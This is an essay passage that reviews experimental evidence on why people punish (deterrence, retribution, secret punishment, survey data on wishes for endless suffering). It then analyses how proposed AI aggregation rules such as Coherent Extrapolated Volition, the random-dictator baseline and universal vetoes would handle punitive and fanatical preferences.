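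Each man played 54 games, and the experimenters paid out only one of them at random, so spending a franc cost him less than 2 centimes on average. The harm to the trustee was just as unlikely to happen, but people may take both the cost and the harm less seriously at those odds. The experiment also provides no evidence about women.

The secret punishers' motive is also hard to determine. They could deduct at most 10 francs, and a trustee who returned nothing had kept at least 10 francs of the investor's money. So they could have wanted only to take back what the trustee had gained by betraying the investor. As with the dictator in his stolen palace, that is different from wanting him to suffer.

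Krasnow and colleagues (2016) offer an evolutionary explanation for punishment that looks pointless in the laboratory. They suggest that the mind responds to cues according to what they meant for our ancestors, even if they mean something else now. If our ancestors could rarely punish anyone in secret, people may have inherited an urge to punish that persists when the punishment is hidden. This might explain why the urge exists, but it wouldn't make the punisher's wish instrumental. Similarly, people probably like sugar because it once helped their ancestors survive, but they don't usually eat cake in order to survive.

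### Whether punishers are trying to say something

Before Crockett's experiment, Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013) noted in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* that the offender in earlier studies could always expect to learn about the punishment. People who looked like retributivists might therefore have been trying to express disapproval or tell the offender about a rule.

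Their first study asked 74 Americans to imagine a game in which one player could destroy up to $2 of another's money. Participants chose whether to let this player have a $4 bonus or to reduce it, at some cost to themselves. Some read that the player knew about the bonus, and others read that he didn't and would never learn of any deduction. A later study with 180 people used real money. In both studies, people were no less likely to punish when the offender would never find out.

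The version with real money also deals with the problem of ill-gotten gains. Player A is due 20 tokens, and player B can destroy up to 10 of them but can't keep any. Player C, who has 10 tokens, then decides whether B gets a payment of 10, 5 or none. If B destroys 10 of A's tokens and C leaves B's payment at 10, all three players end up with 10. Reducing B's payment would therefore make the players less equal, and it wouldn't take back anything B gained.

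But punishing cost C nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up to punish. Nadelhoffer and colleagues also divided their 180 participants into five groups, only two of which played C. With so few punishers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between open and secret punishment. That may be why it found no difference, while Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr found one. Their punishers each made both kinds of decision many times, which makes a difference easier to detect, but may also have drawn the men's attention to the secrecy and encouraged them to respond to it.

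*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* reports a later experiment in Germany that tested whether people punish to reform free riders. In groups of four, each player received €4 and could contribute any of it to a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Players could then spend €1 to take €4 from someone else. Some knew that after the game they would learn whether the others regretted their contributions and how the others would behave next time. The researchers reasoned that people who wanted to reform free riders should spend more on punishment when they could find out whether it worked.

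The 203 participants in the main analysis did not. This is consistent with retribution but is fairly weak evidence for it. About 69 percent of them punished nobody, and the prospect of feedback may have reminded people that punishment might fail. More importantly, the free riders could see their losses in both conditions, so punishers may have wanted free riders to know about the punishment without wanting feedback themselves.

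According to *Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, people seem to expect a punishment that only communicates disapproval to change behaviour as well as one that makes the offender worse off. If so, someone who could send a harmless reprimand but chooses a harmful punishment probably wants something besides better behaviour. In Molnar and colleagues' study of hypothetical choices, most participants chose the harmful punishment over the reprimand.

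### Sentences that ignore deterrence

Games involve small sums and minor wrongs, but psychologists have also asked people to sentence imaginary criminals, changing one fact about the crime at a time to see which facts affect the sentence. As the example of the thief showed, someone who punishes to deter should demand a harsher sentence when offenders are less likely to be caught, while someone who punishes to give offenders what they deserve should care more about how wrong the act was.

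*Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) used this method with Princeton students. In the first experiment, 336 students each read about one crime. Some read about an employee who embezzled money, others about one who illegally dumped toxic waste for profit. In another version, everyone read about embezzlement, but the money went either to underpaid workers overseas or to gambling debts and a lavish lifestyle. The researchers separately varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get.

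On a seven-point scale of severity, the average punishment rose from 4.1 for the less blameworthy crimes to 5.4 for the more blameworthy ones. Making the crime harder to detect, or the sentence more public, changed the average by only about 0.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Students in the first experiment may have overlooked the facts about detection, so in a second experiment, with 329 students, the researchers made both kinds of difference larger and checked that students had noticed them. The more blameworthy crime got about a year in jail and the less blameworthy one three or four weeks, but difficulty of detection and publicity still did not affect the sentences.

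The researchers then explained the theories of desert and deterrence to 96 of these students and asked them to sentence the offender again according to each. When the students aimed to give the offender what he deserved, the average was 3.7, almost the same as their original 3.8. When they aimed to deter, the average rose to 4.8, but it rose just as much for crimes easy to detect. The students seem to have treated deterrence as a reason to be harsher in general.

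In a third experiment, 351 students decided how much a company should spend on catching an embezzler and on preventing similar crimes. They favoured prevention, by 5.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. But they didn't spend more on prevention when the crime was hard to detect, and they did spend more when the embezzler had acted from greed. The sentences they gave him also depended on his reasons and not on how likely he was to be caught.

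Other studies found similar gaps between what people support and how they sentence:

- Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, varied how likely the offender was to commit similar crimes again. Sentences rose with the seriousness of the crime but not with this risk.
- Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found in nationally representative samples that people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences.
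- Supporters of capital punishment often say that it deters murder. According to Carlsmith and colleagues, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross found in 1983 that such supporters did not change their minds when told to assume that it doesn't.

Discussing a later study of the information that mock jurors use, Carlsmith told Science News that "people don't seem to know why they punish" (*Why people punish*).

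That may go a little too far. Carlsmith and colleagues treat concern with the seriousness of a crime as a sign that people punish because offenders deserve it, but Bentham thought that a greater harm justifies doing more to prevent it, including making the people punished suffer more. Someone who wanted only to deter would have good reason to threaten a polluter with a harsher punishment than an embezzler. The stronger evidence that people punish for desert is that students ignored the odds of detection.

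Even this has other explanations. Few people have worked out how a sentence should vary with the odds of being caught, and a student who wanted to deter embezzlers might have guessed that a few months in jail would frighten anyone. Some students may also have wanted deterrence but thought it unfair to give a man a longer sentence because other embezzlers escape. These students would be punishing for the effects, with desert as an upper limit, so a planner would be wrong to classify them with the stranger.

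### Penalties that do harm

In *Intuitions about Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law*, Baron and Ritov (1993) asked students, retired judges, economists and others to set penalties for hypothetical injuries. In one comparison, a company's vaccine or birth-control pill had injured someone. Respondents didn't need to calculate any odds, because they were told what a higher penalty would do. In one version, it would encourage companies to make safer products. In the other, it would lead this company to stop making the product, leaving only more dangerous ones on the market. Most respondents set the same penalty in both versions.

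A person who cared only about safety should have reduced the penalty when it would put patients at risk. But keeping it may make people safer in the longer run. If courts let a company off because it would otherwise withdraw a useful drug, other companies could make the same threat. Respondents may also have doubted that the company would really withdraw the product, or thought, like Rawls, that a judge shouldn't consider such consequences.

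Baron and Ritov also separated penalties from compensation by having the government collect the penalty and pay the victim. People set higher penalties when the money went directly to the victim, even though the company would lose the same amount from a given penalty either way. This suggests that people see a penalty partly as something the wrongdoer owes the person harmed, though they may just have wanted the victim to get more money.

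### When victims can choose something else

If the only choice is between punishing and doing nothing, someone who wants any response at all has to punish. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2014), in *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself*, gave people more options. Suppose player A has $10 and offers player B only $1 of it. B could accept this, or choose one of several other outcomes, including these:

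| B's choice | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $9 | $1 |
| Punish | $1 | $1 |
| Compensate | $9 | $9 |
| Reverse | $1 | $9 |

B gets $9 from either compensation or reversal, but A loses money only under reversal. Victims tended to choose compensation, even though punishing A as well would have cost them nothing. Third parties deciding for someone else tended to choose reversal.

This seems to conflict with the finding in Zurich, where victims punished more than third parties. But the men in Zurich couldn't get their money back, so they could respond to a betrayal only by punishing. Many victims may want punishment mainly as a substitute for compensation and lose interest in it once they are repaid, whereas third parties have lost nothing that anyone could repay.

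If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, it is evidence against the view that victims have the strongest wish to punish. A planner who offered victims only two choices, punishing the offender or letting him go, would be misled about what they want. The pattern doesn't show that their wish to punish should count for less.

People sometimes punish others who have done nothing wrong. In *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had people in 16 cities play a game with a common pot like the one in the German experiment. In some cities, players often paid to punish people who had contributed more than they themselves had. Players in Boston rarely did this, but those in Muscat punished generous players about as much as free riders.

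Some players may punish generous players out of revenge. Generous players tend to punish free riders, and a free rider who has lost money this way may retaliate against generous players in general. Players might also resent someone who makes them look mean, or just want to end up ahead. Crockett and colleagues saw a few cases in which people punished trustees who had returned half the money. These people spent as much on secret punishment as on open punishment, which suggests they wanted to hurt the trustee and didn't care about sending him a message.

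A planner who counted every payment to punish as a wish for justice would therefore count some wishes to hurt people for behaving well.

### Endless punishment

Some people may want an offender to suffer forever, unlike retributivists who want a proportionate sentence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of adults in six countries that measured how common this wish is. The researchers ran it partly because they worry that advanced AI could let people carry out such wishes.

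Respondents said how strongly they agreed with three statements: that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever; that there should be a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever; and that they would create such a system if they could. In separate questions, they said how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain and what proportion of humanity deserves it forever.

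People often agree with a dramatic statement without meaning it. The researchers therefore focused on respondents who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked about duration, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves such pain. One percent is about 80 million people, far more than the few tyrants and murderers respondents might have had in mind.

The results below come from the 1,084 people, out of 3,082, who passed the researchers' quality checks. Each figure is the percentage who met all three conditions.

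| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| There should be such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Many online respondents hurry through surveys to earn more per hour and may answer carelessly, so the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or admitted answering dishonestly. They also asked what proportion of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and excluded anyone for whom this proportion and the proportion they said deserves endless pain added up to more than 110 percent.

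Someone who clicked at random would have about a three in seven chance of agreeing with a given statement and a one in 11 chance of choosing "forever", so about 4 percent of random answers would still meet all the conditions. Random clicking can't explain most of the result, but its effect isn't negligible when the total is 7 or 11 percent.

The comparison between countries is less reliable. In Pakistan, only 13 percent of respondents passed the quality checks. Even among those who did, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 percent also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. When the checks remove so many people, those who remain probably still include more careless respondents than a group that lost few. Professional translators worked on the questions, but the wording may still have meant different things in different languages. None of the samples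 was representative. In the main American sample, 39 percent were atheist or agnostic, more than twice the share in another online sample that was closer to the national average.

Answers to the question about hell are also hard to interpret, because people may want hell to exist so that fear of it makes others behave better. This is an extreme version of the neighbour's motive. The question about what people deserve makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because someone can think that a person deserves endless pain and still want to create hell only as a deterrent.

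Agreement that we should create hell correlated with sadism at 0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is too weak to suggest that the people who agreed were mostly sadists. Agreement correlated slightly more strongly with fanatical attitudes, such as thinking that some sources of knowledge are always right.

The researchers caution that people might never act on their answers to such abstract questions, but add that a powerful enough AI could make acting on a preference as easy as answering a survey. A planner who asks people what they want and then does it would similarly turn their answers into action. Even if only a few percent of the population sincerely want endless punishment for millions of people, simply adding up everyone's preferences may give their wish great weight.

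### What a planner could find out

People's choices are most informative about why they punish when the planner can change what punishment achieves. For example, letting people punish in secret helps to separate the wish to deter from the wish for retribution. But a government can't punish thousands of real criminals in secret to see who still wants them punished, so it would have to rely on experiments with small stakes or on imaginary cases.

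A planner would also learn more about groups than about individuals. Suppose the planner describes an assault to two large random groups. One group is told that everyone will hear of the sentence, and chooses six years on average. The other is told that nobody will hear of it, and chooses four. These averages would be the same whether everyone took two years off a secret sentence, or a third of people saw no point in a secret sentence at all and the rest wanted six years either way.

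The average is enough to estimate how much of the total depends on publicity, so a planner who simply adds up wishes may not need to know which is true. But to treat the neighbour and the stranger differently, the planner would have to be able to tell them apart.

In Zurich, the punishers' stated motives only partly predicted how they spent their money. They rated deterrence at 3.1 out of 5 as a motive for their decisions and retribution at only 1.8. Those who said they cared more about deterrence paid more for the trustee to find out (correlation 0.42), but how strongly people said they wanted retribution had almost no relation to how much they spent on it (correlation 0.02).

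Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may not know their own motives, or may not want to admit to unattractive ones. Both problems would get worse if a planner acted on people's answers. Once people learned that the planner counted the wish for deterrence and ignored the wish for retribution, anyone who wanted an offender to suffer would have a reason to give deterrence as their motive.

People are less likely to do this by accident if they are asked whether they would still want punishment if it prevented nothing, or if the man were innocent. Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked something close to the first question, whether criminals deserve punishment even when it benefits neither the offender nor society. A person who has always talked about deterrence may be surprised by their own answer. But respondents can easily give a false answer, and they may not accept the question's assumption.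 Someone told that a sentence will deter nobody may still think it probably will.

The planner could reduce these problems by comparing people's answers with their choices, and by giving different people different versions of a case so that nobody can tell which fact is being tested. These methods would probably show that a population contains both neighbours and strangers, and very roughly in what proportion. Using them to decide whether any one person's wish should count would be risky.

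The evidence is thinnest on whether third parties in these experiments punished on the victim's behalf or because they believed the wrongdoer deserved it. Experimenters could test this by letting the bystander in the Zurich game ask the punisher to leave the trustee alone. Punishers who were acting for the bystander should then stop paying to take the trustee's money, while those who think he deserves to lose it should continue.

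## How different aggregation rules treat the wish to punish

A planner who can't reliably tell one person's motives from another's might hope that the aggregation rule will distinguish them. Most of the rules considered so far add up people's preferences, with or without corrections. Researchers thinking about very powerful AI systems have also proposed rules under which people first reflect on what they want, bargain, or hold a veto.

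### What people would want after reflection

The best-known of these proposals is from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), who suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense he wants box B.

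The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent" means here. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might give way to a strong and clear one of 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. That should make it hard for strangers to get the man who committed the assault sent to prison purely so that he suffers. But Yudkowsky gave no formula, so it is unclear whether the objections of one offender and a few friends could stop millions of strangers.

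Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests a more definite way to settle disagreements, borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's proposal, a person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament where delegates for each theory bargain over what the person should do. In the version for humanity, each delegate represents one person as they would be after reflection.

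The delegates bargain in the belief that someone will pick one vote at random and carry it out, a fallback known as the random-dictator baseline. Their actual votes decide the matter, but the belief gives them a reason to compromise. A faction with 51 percent of the votes could ignore everyone else if it were sure of winning, but it will look for a deal if it thinks it has a 49 percent chance of losing everything.

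Small groups can also use their bargaining power on whatever matters most to them. According to Arbital, a minority who care strongly about animals could protect them this way, because most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with such an advanced AI.

### Cederborg's objection

The AI researcher Thomas Cederborg noticed that the same feature gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, so that the fault can't lie in how the AI reads people's minds. The argument then runs as follows:

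1. A few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who ought to suffer as much as possible.
2. Their delegates think that even a few votes for this maximum punishment give it some chance of winning the draw, so they will vote for it unless someone offers them something better.
3. The fanatics would rather have a lesser punishment for certain than a small chance of the maximum.
4. The heretics' delegates also believe in the draw, and they fear a small chance of the maximum more than the certainty of something much milder.
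5. Nearly all the delegates therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

The lesser punishment can still be terrible. It only has to be far better than the worst thing a very clever AI could devise.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023, and gave a simpler version with numbers. Suppose that 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Set the value of nothing at 0, heaven at 1 and hell at −100. If the other 99 percent would all choose heaven for everyone, each of them expects this from the draw:

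(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

The fanatics can demand that the AI use all the resources in the universe their way. The others should agree as long as the fanatics leave them unharmed, because the others would be slightly better off with nothing.

The calculation shows what the majority would accept, and the fanatics might settle for less. But suppose every loss to the majority is an equal gain to the fanatics, and vice versa. The fanatics then expect 0.01 from the draw and will reject any deal that leaves the majority above −0.01. The only possible agreement is about as good for the majority as nothing.

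The majority's position gets worse as hell does, even if there are fewer fanatics:

| Share who would create hell | Hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −0.01 | −9.01 | −9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | −0.001 | −999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | About 0 |

At −9.01, the majority would accept a future nine times as bad as heaven is good, which is Cederborg's lesser punishment.

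Refusing on principle to give in to threats protects people against those who make threats only to get something, because the threat then gains them nothing. It doesn't stop these fanatics, who would choose hell whether or not anybody gave in.

A better reply is that hell might not be much worse than heaven is good. Our capacity for suffering may exceed our capacity for happiness, but an advanced AI could perhaps create minds for which the two capacities are equal. If hell were worth −1, the draw would be worth 0.98, and 1 percent of fanatics could extort very little. This reply depends on a guess about minds that don't exist yet, and on the fanatics not asking the AI for something worse.

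Among people who want others to suffer, the random-dictator baseline gives the most power to those who want the most suffering. Someone who wants one man to serve five years in prison can threaten only those five years, so others would concede little to prevent them. They would concede far more to someone who wants everybody to suffer forever. Retributivists who believe in proportionate punishment would therefore have less influence than people who recognise no limit.

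The problem is easy to miss in Bostrom's original setting because moral theories rarely call for harming each other, while some people want to hurt others. Yudkowsky called the problem more than enough reason to abandon the baseline. He added that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to build an AI of this kind.

### Majorities and rescaled sums

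If the delegates knew that the majority would simply win, the fanatics would have nothing to bargain with and the majority would have no reason to bargain. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg imagines that 51 percent of people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the other 49 percent suffer. They win every vote, however little they care. In ordinary politics they would probably leave the minority alone, since persecuting half the country could start a civil war, but a powerful enough AI could remove that risk.

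Majority rule limits what a crowd can do to the man who committed the assault. Suppose five people want him to serve 0, 2, 5, 8 and 100 years, and each prefers sentences closer to their own choice. Five years then beats every other sentence in a head-to-head vote. The last person could ask for 1,000 years without changing the result. But majority rule doesn't account for how much each year hurts the offender, whose wish to go free is just one vote.

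To count strength of feeling as well, a planner could rescale people's utilities so that everyone's vary equally across the available options, and add them up. Cederborg shows that this gives great power to a person who finds exactly one option acceptable and all the others equally worthless.

Suppose there are 10,000 options, and ordinary people find half of them good and half bad. After rescaling, a good option is worth 2 units more to each of them than a bad one. Bob values 9,999 of the options equally, so the method stretches the gap between those and his favourite to about 100 units to make his utilities vary as much as everyone else's. If the others find Bob's favourite bad, he can outweigh 49 of them. With a trillion options, he could outweigh almost 500,000. An AI that could rearrange the whole world would have far more options than that, and Cederborg concludes that Bob would outvote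 billions.

Bob might insist on one exact fate for one particular offender. A stranger who thinks a five-year sentence is right, and a four-year sentence nearly as good, would not have such power.

The planner could instead set everyone's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. Bob would then count for no more than anyone else. But if the options include Yudkowsky's hell, the difference between nothing and heaven is only 1/101 of an ordinary person's scale. A spiteful man who cares only that other people miss out on heaven has a full unit at stake, so he could outweigh 100 of them and keep them out.

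### A veto for everyone

Another proposal keeps the imaginary draw but lets delegates vote only for changes that leave nobody worse off, in their own judgment, than if there were no such AI. The fanatics couldn't threaten anyone with hell, because hell would leave the heretics worse off. This rule is much stricter than the Pareto principle, which doesn't forbid changes that some people oppose.

Cederborg objects that in a population of billions, somebody will oppose any change at all. A reader replied with a small example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and a machine can make 20 more. The heretics want cake and no torture. The fanatic wants cake too, but also wants the heretics to suffer, and minds every cake that a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. Suppose he gets 11 of the new cakes and each heretic gets one. His utility changes by:

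11 − 9 = +2

Each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off and nobody is tortured. But the fanatic gets 11 cakes because of his ill will, when he would have got 2 under an equal division.

Cederborg answered that some people won't trade away their moral commitments. Suppose the fanatic thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that having no AI is better than letting one that neglects this duty decide the world's fate. No number of cakes will persuade him to accept an AI that doesn't punish them. If the AI does punish them, the heretics will object. No option is then acceptable to everyone, so the AI can't act.

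The reader agreed, and suggested comparing each change with an AI that exists but does nothing, so that nobody could object just to the AI's existence. Cederborg replied that another fanatic might not regard an AI that never acts as deciding anything, and so would still prefer it to one that leaves heretics unpunished. The reader found this fanatic less convincing. The veto can also stop the AI when nobody wishes anyone harm. In another of Cederborg's examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion each believe that an AI must rebuild a different temple with the same stones. If each would rather have no AI than one that chooses the wrong temple, together they block every option.

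In the assault case, this rule would block even the neighbour's wish for a safer street if threatening punishment is the only way to achieve it. Anyone planning an assault would be worse off under the threat and could veto it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends replacing the idea of one AI that acts on everybody's combined preferences with many AI systems, each following standards for its own role that the people concerned have negotiated. A fanatic would have less to threaten in such a negotiation. If people failed to agree on a system for advising judges, for example, judges would only have to do without it. But if everyone has to agree, one determined person could still block the system.

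### Letting people decide which wishes about them count

Cederborg thinks the trouble with all these rules is that people have almost no say over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He suggests that the AI should count a preference about any person only if it expresses concern for that person's welfare or that person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics would then not count, so their delegates would have nothing to threaten anyone with.

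In the assault case, the rule excludes the stranger's wish and the sadist's because both are about the offender, neither expresses concern for his welfare, and he presumably disapproves of them. The rule also excludes the neighbour's wish to have him punished, but the neighbour can say instead that they want a safe street. That wish is about the neighbour, so the offender's disapproval does not exclude it. If a prison sentence is the best way to make the street safe, the AI can still impose one.

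The victim fares worse, because the wish that the offender answer for what he did is plainly about the offender, who can therefore veto it. If the victim's claim is like a debt, the veto lets the debtor cancel it. The victim could instead describe the wish, as the neighbour does, as one about their own standing in the community. But if that is enough, the stranger can also describe their wish as one to live in a community that gives wrongdoers what they deserve.

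Cederborg can't easily allow such restatements. He points out that a fanatic may object to an unethical AI instead of directly wishing heretics harm. If "I don't want to live under an AI that lets Steve off" doesn't count as a preference about Steve, fanatics can recover all their bargaining power by rephrasing what they want. But if it does count, the veto seems to apply to the victim's wish too.

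The condition about welfare also leaves a gap, because an inquisitor may sincerely want to burn a heretic to save the heretic's soul. Reflection helps here, since the inquisitor relies on a factual belief that better information could correct. It helps less when someone holds a moral belief, such as Hegel's view that punishment honours the offender as a rational being, and thinks this honour is good for the offender.

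The offender's approval might also depend on whether the AI asks him now or works out what he would say after reflection. Moore hoped that he would welcome punishment if he had done something terrible. A reflective offender might therefore approve of counting the victim's wish, and perhaps even the stranger's. An offender who would never feel guilt could keep refusing, so the rule would give the most protection to the worst offenders.

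Finally, the rule limits which wishes count, but not what the AI may do to satisfy them. Since everyone's wish for safety still counts, the AI might hang the innocent man in Carritt's example. Cederborg regards giving people this kind of say as necessary for safety, but far from sufficient.

### The comparison with Sen

Cederborg illustrates his condition with a man called Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer wants to crack them. All of them feel equally strongly, and nobody cares about autonomy as a principle. Cederborg argues that an AI that does what the group wants would have to change Dave, while one that gives people a say over preferences about themselves would leave him alone, so no AI can do both.

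In Sen's liberal paradox, the case of the prude and the lewd man, individual control also conflicts with what others want, but both men prefer the outcome that overrides that control, so protecting it violates the Pareto principle. Dave's case involves no such violation because Dave objects to the change.

Cederborg's rule could resolve Sen's case much as Gibbard suggested. Each man could approve of the AI counting the other's meddlesome wish, and the prude would then read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which both men prefer to the lewd man reading it. They would have to approve together, because if only the prude's wish counted, nobody would read the book, which is the prude's favourite outcome and the lewd man's least favourite.

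Sen's principle and Cederborg's rule also differ in how much control they give people. Sen was concerned with personal matters, such as what someone reads in private. Cederborg's rule covers any preference about a person, including a victim's wishes about the person who harmed them. Unlike Dave's knuckles, an assault concerns someone else too, so a planner could accept Sen's principle and still deny that the offender alone should decide how he answers for it.

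### Whether the wish to punish would survive reflection

If reflection turned fanatics into ordinary people, they would cause little trouble for any of these rules. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, the enemies of Romeo's family in Shakespeare's play, but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations.

In a more detailed case from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, and the reason he gives is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred does not include killing Steve.

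Yudkowsky's method removes wishes that people don't want counted, so it removes Fred's hatred, which he disapproves of. A victim who is ashamed of wanting revenge may be like Fred. But the stranger thinks that offenders ought to suffer, and might hope to become more committed to justice. A contented sadist has no wish to change, so the method would not remove his cruel desires.

Cederborg expects some punitive wishes to survive reflection for a similar reason. A fanatic may feel, without having reasoned his way there, that an AI that lets heretics go is evil, in which case reflection has no mistaken step to correct. New facts may change what people believe will happen without changing what they value. Cederborg also warns against designing the reflection process to make fanatics harmless, because it would then misrepresent them and might distort other people's values too.

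The reader who proposed the cake example roughly guessed that there was a 20 percent chance such convictions would disappear. The word "heretic" might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe, and some moral differences may exist only because people have experienced or thought about different things. Another commenter guessed that nobody would favour eternal torture after reflection.

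That seems more plausible for heresy than for assault. Someone who wants heretics to suffer usually believes that the heretics have offended a god, and might change their mind if they learned that no such god exists. The stranger's belief that the man attacked someone is true. Moore has thought about punishment for much of his career and still believes that the guilty deserve it, while Parfit, after comparable reflection, held that no one could deserve to suffer. Their disagreement suggests that more thought alone may not settle the matter. It is weaker evidence that anyone would still want endless punishment, since retributivists like Moore insist that punishment be proportionate to the wrong.

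Arbital describes a further safeguard in case reflection isn't enough. The people who helped build the AI, as they would be after reflection, would get a single vote on whether to accept the result for humanity as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would start again without the parts of people's extrapolated wills that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. This should remove the fanatics and the sadist. It would probably keep a stranger who cared about the offender's welfare but still thought he deserved five years.

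How many minds reflection has to change depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose that 1 percent of 8 billion people now sincerely want endless punishment for others, which the survey on the subject suggests is possible, and that reflection changes the minds of all but one in a thousand of them, leaving 80,000. A majority vote could ignore them. Under the random-dictator baseline, they could still take away nearly everything if hell were 100,000 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone has a veto, any one of them could stop the AI from doing anything.
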